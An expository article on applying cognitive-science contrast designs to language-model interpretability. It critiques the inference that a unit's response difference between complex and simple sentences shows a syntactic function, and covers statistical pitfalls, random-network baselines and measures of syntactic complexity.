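# Cognitive-experiment methods for interpreting language models, and what a unit's response difference shows about its function

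## What is borrowed from cognitive experiments, and what is inferred?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Large ones contain billions of numbers set by a training procedure rather than chosen by engineers, so a person who can print every number may still not know what any of them does. Interpretability research tries to find out. Some of its methods come from cognitive science, the study of how minds and brains process information, which has faced the same problem with brains for much longer. Cognitive scientists usually present two sets of stimuli that differ in one respect, record how some part of the brain responds to each set, and infer that part's function from the difference.

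Researchers now apply the same method to the internal units of language models. To study syntax, the rules by which words combine into phrases and sentences, they would give the model sentences with elaborate structure and sentences with plain structure, and look for units that respond more strongly to the elaborate ones. They would conclude that these units handle syntax and that the others have some other function. A 2023 review described the inference in nearly these terms. The inference rests on several assumptions, and experiments on language models provide evidence about each of them.

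### What a language model computes

Given the words *The reporter that attacked the*, a language model returns the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole sentence is the product p(w1) × p(w2 | w1) × p(w3 | w1, w2) and so on, where the bar means "given". Strictly, the vocabulary consists of tokens, which may be words or pieces of words, but most common English words are one token each.

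Almost all current large models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that is thousands long in larger models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two components. The attention component compares pairs of word positions and moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so the word *reporter* can affect the computation at a verb several words later. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. Both components add their output to the vector already at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each word in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

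A unit is one number in this internal state. It may be a single dimension of the residual stream or an MLP neuron, which computes a = f(w · x + b). The neuron multiplies the incoming vector x by its stored weights w, adds a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f, which in the simplest version turns negative values into zero. It then multiplies its own fixed output vector by the result and adds that to the residual stream. A unit's activation is its value at a given word position in a given input, so a nine-word sentence yields nine activations per unit. Most models that generate text work strictly from left to right, so a unit's activation at the fourth word depends only on the first four words.

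Several of the experiments below used an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It processes one word at a time and carries a fixed-size state from each word to the next. A unit in an LSTM is one number in that state.

Researchers can inspect every activation in a language model, and the same sentence produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding. Neuroscientists can't measure a brain this completely or repeatably. But the activations aren't labeled with what they represent, so researchers turned to the experimental designs of cognitive science to find out.

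### Subtraction, from reaction times to brain scans

Franciscus Donders, a Dutch physiologist, wanted to know how long mental operations take. Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders* describes two of the tasks that he and his student De Jaager used in the 1860s. In the simple task, a person presses a button when a light bulb comes on. In the choice task, there are two bulbs, each with its own button, and the person must press the button for whichever bulb lights up. Both tasks require seeing a light and moving a finger, but only the choice task requires choosing. If someone needs 200 milliseconds for the simple task and 280 for the choice task, then choosing takes 80 milliseconds.

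That subtraction yields the duration of choosing only if the measurement is a sum of one part from the process of interest, A1, and further parts from everything else, A2 to An. Subtracting a baseline that contains A2 to An then leaves A1. *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) calls this condition additivity. Donders himself had doubts about it by the time he reported the work in *The speed of mental processes* (1868). He compared his method to watching a person enter a room first from one side and then from another to do something there, and said one should not expect that person to leave by a third door after the same interval both times. An extra step may likewise change the steps around it. Psychologists later called the assumption that it does not "pure insertion".

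Alexander and his co-authors also object that the usual averaging over trials removes waves of activity that travel across the cortex. This objection has no obvious counterpart in a transformer, where every activation has a fixed location in the network and a word position. The problem with the doors does apply to transformers, because a harder sentence may alter the computation throughout a network instead of adding one operation to an otherwise unchanged set.

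Brain imaging adopted Donders's subtraction design but compares brain activity instead of reaction times. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. An experimenter maps these changes under two conditions and subtracts one map from the other, a comparison called a contrast. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on a related technique, describes the standard design, in which the two conditions present similar input and require similar output, such as a button press, but differ in the processing between. If a region is more active in one condition, the experimenter can have "some confidence", according to the primer, that the region takes part in a process specific to that condition. The primer recommends using several different control conditions to increase that confidence.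 The conclusion is only that a region takes part in a process, and the primer draws no corresponding conclusion about regions that show no difference.

### Localizers

Researchers can also use a contrast to find the brain region they want to study. The same function sits in slightly different places in different people's brains, so averaging across many brains blurs its location. A functional localizer avoids this problem. As *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* explains, researchers use a contrast to identify a region in each person's brain, then examine how that region responds to the other conditions they are interested in.

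The best-known example for language comes from Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*. Their participants read sentences such as THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG and lists of pronounceable nonsense such as BOKER DESH HE THE DRILES LER CICE FRISTY'S. The researchers built the nonsense words by recombining syllables from the real words, and checked that the real and nonsense words did not differ significantly in number of letters or how common their letter pairs were.

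One rival explanation was that participants paid more attention to sentences because they are more interesting than nonsense. In the second experiment, thirteen new participants had to remember whether a given item had appeared in the string they had just read. This task is harder for nonsense (85.5% correct, against 98.4% for sentences), so nonsense should take more effort, but the brain maps still looked much the same. A third group of twelve both read and listened. Thirteen regions passed the tests, which required, among other things, that the effect reappear in data not used to choose the regions, in new people and in the other modality. Three of the thirteen were marginal on one test.

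Fedorenko and colleagues presented the contrast between sentences and lists of nonsense words as a dependable way to find the same regions in every brain, and left the question of what those regions compute to later studies. Sentences have both word meanings and grammatical structure, and lists of nonsense words have almost neither, so the contrast cannot separate their effects. The study included two intermediate conditions that might have done so: scrambled lists of real words, and "jabberwocky" sentences with English grammar and invented content words. In most regions, both produced a response between those to sentences and nonsense lists. This could mean that the regions process both meaning and structure, but the researchers point out that the materials may also have failed to separate the two. A scrambled list can contain a stray phrase like *the leaves*, and a jabberwocky sentence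 still reveals which nonsense word names a thing and which an action.

*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, a later study with the same contrast, selects the 10% of voxels in each search area that respond most strongly to sentences relative to nonwords. This rule always selects some voxels, however weak the effect. That does little harm in a localizer, because the conclusions rest on a later measurement.

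### The proposal of 2023

*Language Cognition and Language Computation Human and Machine Language Understanding* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), a review first published in Chinese, surveys what cognitive science and computer science could learn from each other about language. One weakness it lists in current models is that researchers cannot analyse what operation each unit performs on the input. Its closing discussion suggests a remedy, the last of five directions for research on machines.

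The remedy is to compare the model's responses to two groups of sentences, one high and one low in syntactic complexity, that are "basically the same" in length, meaning and so on. Syntactic complexity is how elaborate a sentence's structure is, measured, for instance, by how deeply its clauses are nested or how far apart its dependent words are. According to the review, if some units are significantly more active on the complex sentences, they are "responsible for encoding syntactic information"; otherwise, they are not.

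Wang and colleagues offer this passage as an illustration of how one might borrow from cognitive experiments. It is a few sentences long, with no accompanying experiment, named model or example sentences, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finding that needs refuting. The passage is valuable because it makes explicit an inference that plenty of interpretability work relies on without writing down, namely that a difference shows that a unit has the function and the lack of a difference shows that it does not.

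The negative half goes well beyond the imaging tradition as the near-infrared primer and Fedorenko's group practise it. It probably comes partly from the review's account of hypothesis testing, in which a result eliminates either a hypothesis or its opposite. On that account, a unit must fall on one side or the other. Elsewhere the review is more careful, and warns that experiments with tightly controlled sentences may support conclusions only about sentences of that kind. This warning applies just as much to its own proposal.

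### An earlier borrowing: how long a unit remembers

The review could cite earlier work that had applied neuroscience methods to single units. Lakretz and colleagues (2019) studied units that track grammatical number and syntax. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020) examined how far back the preceding text still affects each unit's activation.

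Chien and colleagues borrowed their method from measurements of human brains. They took 77 long sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by a comma and the word *and*. An LSTM processed each second part after its original first part and after first parts taken at random from elsewhere in the novel. The words of the second part are the same in both conditions, so any difference in a unit's activation there must come from the earlier text. The difference vanishes almost at once in units with a short memory and persists in those with a long one. Wang and colleagues reverse this relationship in their summary of the study. Chien and colleagues defined a unit's timescale as roughly the number of words it takes for the difference to fall by half.

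Chien and colleagues could measure the timescales of 635 units in the upper layer. About 70% had timescales under three words, and about 13% had timescales over seven. The syntax unit from the 2019 work had a timescale of about seven words, and 63 other units had longer ones. So a long timescale does not show that a unit is syntactic, and Chien and colleagues say that the function of almost all the long-timescale units is unknown.

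They then went further than the 2023 proposal by switching units off, an operation known as ablation. They used the pattern of connections to pick out nine "controller" units and ten "integrator" units, and ablated each group separately. Without the controllers, the model predicted words worse in general than a model that had lost the same number of random units. Without the integrators, it did worse only on the last words of sentences, where the most context has built up. The analysis was preliminary, and the link between timescale and connections did not reappear in two other networks. Still, unlike a contrast of complex and simple sentences, the study keeps the words the same at the moment of measurement and uses an intervention to check what the measurement suggested.

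### Two sentences about a reporter

The 2023 review gives no sentences, so a pair is needed to make its proposal concrete. This one will serve throughout:

- The reporter that attacked the senator admitted the error.
- The reporter that the senator attacked admitted the error.

Both sentences contain the same nine words. In the first, the reporter attacks the senator. Linguists call *that attacked the senator* a subject relative clause because *reporter* is the understood subject of *attacked*. In the second, the senator attacks the reporter, and *that the senator attacked* is an object relative clause because *reporter* is the understood object. Researchers generally treat the object version as more complex. In that version a second noun comes between *reporter* and *attacked*, whereas in the subject version *attacked* directly follows *that*.

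We can record an MLP neuron's activation at each word of the two sentences. In a left-to-right model, the values are identical on *The reporter that*, because the sentences are the same up to that point, and can diverge from the fourth word on. Over the final three words, *admitted the error*, the current words are the same again and only the preceding context differs, much as in the timescale experiment. The neuron's response difference is the gap between its average activation for object clauses and its average for subject clauses, taken over many such pairs. If the average is higher for object clauses, then under the 2023 rule the neuron is responsible for encoding syntactic information.

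### The whole model as an experimental subject

An older method in language-model research, easily confused with this one, also borrows from psychology but treats the entire model as a participant in an experiment, without examining its units. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) did this with four models in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*. Instead of timing a person's reading word by word, they computed each word's surprisal, S = −log2 p, where p is the word's probability given the preceding words. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of three bits. They used surprisal as a stand-in for reading time because it predicts well how long people spend on a word.

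One of their experiments used the sentence *As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office.* The opening *As* signals that a main clause is still to come. If a model keeps track of this, adding *As* should make the clause about the nurse less surprising and make it more surprising for the sentence to end right after *textbook*. Across 23 sentences of this pattern, all four models passed the first test, but only two passed the second. One of the two was an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, the same network whose units Chien and colleagues measured a year later.

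The word probabilities show that the network as a whole behaves as though it represented being inside a subordinate clause, but not which of its units, if any in particular, are involved. A contrast of activations points to particular units, but does not show whether the model's predictions depend on them. Futrell and colleagues drew conclusions about behaviour from measurements of behaviour. The 2023 proposal needs more assumptions, because it infers a unit's function from measurements of its activity.

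### Five steps in the inference

The rule depends on five assumptions. Its positive half requires all of the first four, so if any one of them is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. Its negative half relies on the fifth, which could be false even if the other four were true.

1. The difference is real. A model has thousands of units in every layer, and on any two sets of sentences some of them will differ in their averages. The difference has to exceed what the accidents of sentence choice would produce.

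2. Only syntax differs. The reporter sentences share every word, yet they describe different events, and a reader or a model may find one of them less expected than the other. If anything besides structure varies along with complexity, the unit may be responding to that.

3. Responding means encoding. A unit that is more active on complex sentences at least carries a hint that the sentence is complex. Whether it thereby represents the structure, such as who attacked whom, is a separate matter, and the answer depends on what one means by "encode".

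4. Encoding means being used. Information can be present in a unit while the rest of the network ignores it. Neuroscience knows the gap well. Wang and colleagues themselves report that studies of brain damage tie a language function to a few key areas, while scans of the same function show activity across a much wider network. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required* states a case of it in its title. The word "responsible" in the 2023 rule passes over this step, since it can mean either that a unit carries the information or that the model relies on it.

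5. No difference means no role. A unit might do syntactic work on simple and complex sentences equally, or only in combination with other units, and its average would then stay flat. The rule as written is stricter still, because it counts only units that are more active on the complex side. A neuron that responded reliably to subject clauses and fell silent on object clauses would land among those with no part in syntax.

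## How is a unit's response difference measured, and when is it more than chance?

The 2023 rule depends on whether a unit is significantly more active on complex sentences, but Wang and colleagues don't specify how to measure activity or test for significance. Anyone who runs the experiment has to choose both methods, and different choices can identify different units.

### From two sets of sentences to a ranking of units

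The researcher runs both sets of sentences through the model and records every unit's activation at every word. For each sentence, the researcher then reduces a unit's activations to a single number, which can be the activation at one chosen word or the average over all the words. The researcher also decides whether to keep the sign of that number or use its absolute value. Each unit now has two lists of numbers, one per set of sentences, and a statistic measures how far apart the lists are. The researcher ranks the units by this statistic and keeps those at the top.

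Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* to look for units that distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In each of seven models, they took the absolute values of the activations at the last token of every sentence, computed Welch's t-statistic for each unit (one dimension of the residual stream), and kept the 1% of units with the highest t-values. The same steps could be used to compare complex sentences with simple ones.

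Welch's t is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error:

t = (m1 − m2) / √(s1²/n1 + s2²/n2)

Here m1 and m2 are the unit's average activations on the complex and the simple sentences, s1 and s2 are the standard deviations, and n1 and n2 are the numbers of sentences. The standard error is roughly how much the difference would vary if one drew new sentences of the same two kinds. Suppose a unit averages 0.9 on 100 complex sentences and 0.6 on 100 simple ones, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.8. The standard error is √(0.01 + 0.0064), or 0.128, so t is 0.3/0.128, or 2.3. Dividing by the standard error also keeps outlier units, whose activations are many times larger than their neighbours', from ranking highest just because their activations are large.

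Welch's formula treats the two lists as unrelated. That wastes information when the sentences come in matched pairs, because a unit that is very active on one reporter sentence will probably be very active on its partner too. A paired test takes the difference within each pair and divides the average difference by its standard error. If the two lists in the example have a correlation of 0.9, the paired t is 6.7. Units differ in how strongly their values correlate within pairs, so a paired test can rank them in a different order than Welch's formula does.

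### Which word, and which sign?

The choice of word can change which unit ranks first. The invented units below respond to pairs like the two reporter sentences, and each number is how much more active a unit is on the object clause. The units have equal spread under each way of measuring, so the unit with the largest difference also has the largest t.

| Unit | More active on object clauses | Sixth word | Last word | Average of nine words |
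|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | by 2.0, at the sixth word only | 2.0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| B | by 0.8, at the last word only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| C | by 0.7, at every word from the fourth on | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.47 |

Unit A has the largest response difference at the sixth word, unit B at the last word, and unit C on average across the sentence. Each measure has a drawback. The sixth word is *attacked* in the object version and *senator* in the subject version, so unit A may simply respond to verbs. The last word avoids that problem because it is *error* in both versions, but a unit that tracks the relative clause may have stopped responding by then. The average includes the three identical opening words, where responses can't differ, and more such words would make the average difference smaller.

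The sign matters because a dimension of the residual stream can be negative, so "more active" can mean either a higher value or a larger absolute value. If a unit is near −3 on complex sentences and near −1 on simple ones, its response difference is −2 with signs, and the 2023 rule does not count it as syntactic. With absolute values the difference is +2, and the unit does count. A unit near +1 on complex sentences and near −1 on simple ones has a difference of 2 with signs and 0 with absolute values. Dropping the signs seems hard to justify in that case, since later layers multiply the value by fixed weights and a change of sign reverses its effect on them. The choice makes no difference for an MLP neuron that turns negative values into zero.

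Kryvosheieva's group ranked units by the highest t, which leaves out units that respond more strongly to the other set of sentences. Ranking by the absolute value of t would include them.

### 87,040 tests at once

One of the seven models, Google's Gemma-3-4B, has 34 layers with 2,560 residual-stream dimensions each, which makes 87,040 units. Testing each one gives 87,040 p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a t at least as far from zero as the observed one if the unit's true averages were equal. By convention, a result is significant when p is below 0.05. If complexity had no effect on any unit, about 5% of them, or roughly 4,350, would still pass on average. The number in any one experiment could be far from 4,350, because all the units process the same sentences and an unusual sample can shift thousands of them together.

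The simplest way to correct for testing many units is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 87,040 units, p has to be below about 0.0000006, which requires an absolute t value of about 5 or more. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected proportion of false positives among the units that pass, so it allows a few false positives but misses fewer real differences.

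Keeping the top 1% of units, like keeping the top 10% in the fMRI localizer, uses no threshold, so it always selects 870 units in Gemma-3-4B. Even if complexity had no effect, the lowest-ranked of the 870 would have a t of about 2.3, above the 1.96 required for a single test at the 0.05 level, so every selected unit would look significant on its own.

Neuroscientists have a famous example of this mistake. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in interpretability research, a standard analysis at the time found voxels that significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis did not correct for the number of voxels tested.

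### A significant difference can be tiny

A correction deals with the number of units. It doesn't deal with the number of sentences, which affects t just as much. When the two sets are the same size n and the spread is the same in both, Welch's formula reduces to

t = d√(n/2)

where d is the effect size, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. With d = 0.1 and 5,000 sentences in each set, √(n/2) is 50 and t is 5. A difference of a tenth of a standard deviation is then enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold for the whole model.

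An effect that small is hard to see in individual sentences. If activations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen complex sentence produces a higher activation than a randomly chosen simple one 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With d = 1, it does so 76% of the time.

A program can easily produce 500,000 sentences of each kind by filling in templates, and with that many sentences, an effect of d = 0.01 is statistically significant. Hardly any unit in a trained network will have exactly the same average response to two different kinds of sentence, so a large enough sample would make the difference significant for nearly every unit.

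This is a problem for both halves of the 2023 rule. The same unit could count as having no part in syntax in an experiment with 200 sentences and as encoding syntax in one with 200,000, even though the model has not changed. Researchers can avoid this by reporting each unit's d with its margin of error, or by choosing a minimum effect size before looking at the data.

### The sentences are the sample

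A language model responds identically each time to the same sentence, so the difference between a unit's average responses to two particular sets of sentences is an exact number. A significance test is useful only when a researcher makes a claim about complex sentences in general, which is uncertain because other sentences would have given other averages.

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark identified the corresponding error in experiments on people, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Suppose an experimenter finds that people recognise twenty verbs more slowly than twenty nouns. The usual analysis at the time tested whether the result would hold for new participants, but treated the forty words as if they were the whole language. If three of the verbs were unusually hard, the result would reappear with new participants who saw the same words, but might disappear with new words.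 Clark argued that experimenters should treat their words, like their participants, as a random sample.

Testing a single model is like testing one participant who always responds the same way to the same sentence, so the only sampling is of language. The sample size n should therefore count independent samples of language. Nine words from one sentence are not nine independent observations, because they share a context. A thousand sentences from one template may not be independent either. If they all use one of ten verbs, one odd verb affects about a hundred sentences, and for any effect that depends on the verb, the sample size is closer to ten. A researcher can account for this by averaging the results for each verb's sentences and testing the ten averages.

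The sentences used to select units also shouldn't be used to measure them. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned neuroscientists about this mistake, often called double dipping, in *Circular Analysis in Systems Neuroscience* (2009). Suppose again that complexity has no effect on any unit, and that a researcher has 100 sentences of each kind. The top 1% of units will have an average t of about 2.7 by chance. Dividing that by √50 gives an average effect size of 0.38, which looks respectable but is entirely due to chance. On new sentences, the same units would show an average effect of about zero.

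The remedy is to select the units on one half of the sentences and measure them on the other. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a similar split to check whether their selection was stable. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they divided 1,000 sentence pairs into halves and found the top 1% of units using each half separately. Averaged across models, the two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. Chance would give 1%, and the overlap was 1.03% when the researchers randomly assigned the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" to sentences that were all grammatical.

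This is strong evidence that the rankings reflect a stable difference between the two kinds of sentence, but it doesn't show that the difference is syntactic. If the ungrammatical sentences also tended to contain rarer word combinations, this would be true in both halves of the data, and the same units would rank highest in each.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

The salmon's counterpart in interpretability is a randomly initialised network, which has a language model's architecture but random weights. It hasn't been trained on any text, so it can't have learned grammar. If a method finds a syntax unit in such a network, the finding is weak evidence of learned syntax.

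*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which common methods produce plausible findings in random networks. These methods include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, and probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property such as part of speech from activations. Sparse autoencoders, which re-describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, have found apparently interpretable features in random transformers. Searches for circuits have also produced plausible findings in random networks, as has causal abstraction, a family of methods that match a network's internal states to the steps of a simpler algorithm. Both rely on interventions, so intervening on a network does not guarantee that researchers will avoid the problem.

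The paper includes its own small demonstration using BERT, a 2018 transformer that reads a sentence in both directions, with random weights in place of the trained ones. The input is 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. The analysis averages the activations over each sentence, then correlates the main directions of variation in every layer with whether the review is positive or negative. Several of the correlations have p < 0.05, but they are weak, and a correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove their significance. However, a probe on the same random activations also predicts the sentiment better than one would expect from a network that has learned nothing. The paper describes such cases as harder because the effect is large compared with chance, and only a comparison with random networks shows that it doesn't depend on training.

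Its proposed test starts with a statistic T that measures how well a finding fits, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher applies the identical method to the trained network and to B randomised ones, and computes

p = (1 + number of randomised networks whose T is at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. Besides randomising all the weights, a researcher can randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Each comparison tests a different explanation of the result. The paper recommends that researchers state which comparison they used, how uncertain the finding is, and the scope of the claim.

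Three experiments, each with 100 randomised networks, show how much the comparison matters. In the first, probes on trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences. At every layer they did far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised networks. The second used part-of-speech probes on 500 sentences, and only the middle layers did better than the randomised networks, although such probes had long been a standard example of syntax in BERT.

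The third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model, Pythia-160m, on their names. This time the randomised networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors that stand for words before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% after passing through random layers. By the end of the network, the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they had added something, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

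### What an untrained network can rule out

Random networks do well on such tests because different words enter as different vectors, and the vectors are usually still different after several random layers. A probe can then learn which of the resulting vectors belong to nouns. The same applies to a contrast between two sets of sentences. At the sixth word of the reporter pair, where one sentence has *attacked* and the other has *senator*, most units in an untrained network will have different activations. If all the pairs follow this pattern and reuse a handful of verbs and nouns, some of the differences will be consistent enough across pairs to produce a high t.

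If an untrained network contains as many strongly responding units as the trained one, and their effects are just as large, the architecture and the choice of words are enough to explain the response differences, without any learned grammar. This comparison is useful and takes little work for a scientific control.

Beating the untrained baseline doesn't show that a unit responds to syntax, because training also teaches a model which words are common, which nouns tend to attack or be attacked, and which words usually follow others. A unit that responds to any of these will beat the baseline too. The comparison can therefore rule out only explanations that require no learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls removing such false findings a low bar.

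The baseline comparison measures only how much BERT's trained layers add to the information already in the word vectors. As the paper points out, much of the information about nouns and verbs is in those vectors and survives the random layers. The first and last layers may therefore still contain this information, even though they didn't beat the baseline for parts of speech.

Unit 500 of layer 10 in a random network has no particular relation to unit 500 of layer 10 in the trained one, so comparing units one to one makes little sense. With the formula for p, it would also take more than 1.7 million random networks before a unit could pass the Bonferroni threshold for Gemma-3-4B. It's easier to record the highest t across all units in each of 100 random networks. A unit in the trained network whose t exceeds all 100 of these values has a p of 0.0099. This p already accounts for the number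 of units, because each random network has as many units as the trained one.

### Comparing one kind of syntax with another

A high t shows that a unit responds to a contrast, and leaves open whether it would respond as strongly to any other. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, built that comparison into the measurement. They used minimal pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, grouped by the phenomenon involved, such as the agreement between a subject and its verb. Subtracting the activations for one member of a pair from those for the other gives a vector of differences. Cosine similarity measures whether two such vectors point the same way, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for unrelated directions to −1 for opposite ones. Their Syntactic Sensitivity Index, which other researchers also call a selectivity index,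 is

SSI = (average similarity between pairs of the same phenomenon) − (average similarity between pairs of different phenomena)

If the average similarity is 0.30 between two agreement pairs and 0.05 between an agreement pair and a pair from another phenomenon, the index is 0.25. The subtraction removes similarity due to whatever all ungrammatical sentences have in common, so a model that responded to every kind of error in the same way would score zero, however strong the response.

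The index was near zero early in training. This is some evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that pairs of the same phenomenon resemble each other only because they swap the same words. Even a random network represents different words differently, so an effect of word identity alone should have appeared from the start. The index could still reflect word effects that depend on training, such as a learned response to the difference between *is* and *are*.

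Cosine similarity works for many units together, but for a single unit each vector is one number, so the similarity can only be 1 or −1. The search for individual neurons therefore needed a separate measure. Kryvosheieva and colleagues summarize it as how strongly a unit's activation separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon relative to the others.

Duan and colleagues also compared training runs that started from different random numbers, and found that only 1.49% of the top neurons were the same. The neurons they found may still be more than chance findings, because training can place the same function in any of thousands of interchangeable positions. A neuron's number in one run therefore doesn't indicate its function in another. Clark's question about participants also applies to training runs. A finding that a certain neuron responds to agreement is about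 one trained network. A more general claim has to concern something that recurs across runs, such as how many neurons of this kind there are or which layers contain them.

### Frequency tagging

The last method in this group replaces the two sets of sentences with a single stream of words in a regular rhythm. In 2016, Ding and colleagues played people one-syllable words at a steady four per second. Every two words formed a phrase and every four a sentence, so phrases came at 2 Hz (twice per second) and sentences at 1 Hz. Recordings of their brain activity had peaks at these two frequencies. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (An, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the MLP neurons of six language models, including GPT-2 and versions of Gemma and Llama.

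They joined four-word sentences into one long text and recorded each neuron's activation at every word. A model has no clock, so they treated the words as if they arrived four per second. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, then gives the strength of the neuron's response at 1 Hz and 2 Hz. With only four words to a cycle, the calculation is short. If x1 to x4 are the neuron's average activations at the four positions in the sentence, the strengths are, apart from a constant factor,

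1 Hz: √((x1 − x3)² + (x2 − x4)²)

2 Hz: |x1 − x2 + x3 − x4|

So frequency tagging is also a measure of response differences, with word positions in the place of sentence types.

An and colleagues selected neurons in two steps. They first shuffled each neuron's activations 1,000 times and kept the neuron if its real value fell outside the range containing 95% of the shuffled values. About 5% of neurons would pass this step by chance at each frequency. Those that passed were spread almost evenly over the layers, as expected if most had passed by chance or if nearly every neuron responded to the regular pattern.

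The second step compares the response to the original text with the response to a version in which the words of each sentence are in random order. For each neuron n and frequency f, this gives a standardised difference z, and the neuron stays in if

z(n) ≥ μ + 2σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z across neurons. Neurons that pass at 1 Hz are "sentence neurons", those that pass at 2 Hz are "phrase neurons", and some are both.

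All six models had neurons of each kind. Most were in the later layers in the Llama models and GLM-4, in the middle layers in GPT-2, and in the early layers in the Gemma models. They made up to 27% of a layer in Gemma, 22% in Gemma 2, 11% in Llama 2, and 4.5% in Llama 3.1. An and colleagues suggest that the newer versions may have shifted capacity from syntax to other abilities. This is hard to judge because the selection rule depends on the mean (μ) and spread (σ) within each model. If every neuron in a model became twice as sensitive to syntax, μ and σ would also double, and the same neurons would pass.

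A bigger concern is what produces the peaks. Take sentences with an adjective, a noun, a verb and another noun, such as *old dogs chase cats*. The formulas give the following strengths for four imaginary neurons:

| Neuron is active on | Activations | 1 Hz | 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| nouns | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| verbs | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the first word of a sentence | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
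| both words of the first phrase | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 0 |

A neuron that responds to nouns looks like a phrase neuron, and one that responds to verbs looks like both a phrase neuron and a sentence neuron. Frank and Yang showed in 2018, in work on human brains, that regularly spaced types of words could produce the peaks without any phrase structure. An and colleagues shuffled the word order to address this problem. But shuffling destroys the regular spacing of nouns along with the phrases, so the noun neuron loses its peak in the shuffled text and still passes the test. As An and colleagues say, the control isolates the contribution of syntax and words together, so the method can't attribute a peak to syntax alone.

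The table is also relevant to An and colleagues' finding that sentence and phrase neurons occur in the same layers. The correlation across layers was between 0.75 and 0.99 in the six models, while regions of the human brain showed no such relation. They take this as a sign that the models process sentences and phrases in similar ways. Some of the correlation could come from the arithmetic, since the response of a neuron to one position in the sentence has equal strength at both frequencies.

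The same caution applies to their tests on more natural text, because sentence length alone determines where the peaks fall. With eight-word sentences they found peaks at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 Hz, which they linked to whole sentences, four-character phrases, groups of two or three, and two-character words in Chinese. With nine-word sentences the peaks moved to about 0.44, 0.89, 1.33 and 1.78 Hz. At four words per second, any pattern that repeats every eight words can have peaks only at multiples of 0.5 Hz, and a nine-word pattern only at multiples of about 0.44 Hz. Any evidence about phrases would therefore have to come from the heights of the peaks. In Wikipedia text, which also had eight words to a sentence but much less regular wording, the peaks were lower and closer to those of the shuffled version.

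## Do complex and simple sentences differ only in syntax?

The 2023 rule requires sentences of high and low syntactic complexity that are otherwise "basically the same". To find them, a researcher needs a measure of complexity, but the common measures classify different sentences as complex. The researcher also has to keep everything else equal, which is difficult because changing a sentence's structure usually changes its meaning and how predictable its words are.

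### Measures of complexity

*Revisiting the Phenomenon of Syntactic Complexity Convergence on German Dialogue Data* (Wang and Buschmeier, 2024) reviews several measures that linguists use for syntactic complexity. The simplest is the number of words. Another is the number of subordinate clauses, such as relative clauses, or how deeply they nest. A node count is the number of phrases when the sentence is drawn as a tree of phrases. Dependency measures use a different tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, such as a noun to its verb. The depth of this tree is the largest number of links between the main verb and any other word. Dependency distance is how many positions apart two linked words are.

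The table gives four measures for each of four nine-word sentences. The first three come from *Brain Activation Modulated by Sentence Comprehension* (Just, Carpenter and colleagues, 1996).

| Sentence | Subordinate clauses | Phrases | Depth of dependency tree | Total dependency distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter attacked the senator and admitted the error. | 0 | 7 | 3 | 13 |
| The reporter that attacked the senator admitted the error. | 1 | 10 | 4 | 15 |
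| The reporter that the senator attacked admitted the error. | 1 | 10 | 4 | 18 |
| I think that you know that she left early. | 2 | 12 | 3 | 14 |

The last sentence is the most complex by the first two measures and among the simplest by the other two. The two sentences with relative clauses differ only in dependency distance. The claim that a unit "encodes syntactic complexity" could therefore refer to any of these measures, and a unit that tracks one of them may seem unresponsive when the researcher sorts sentences by another.

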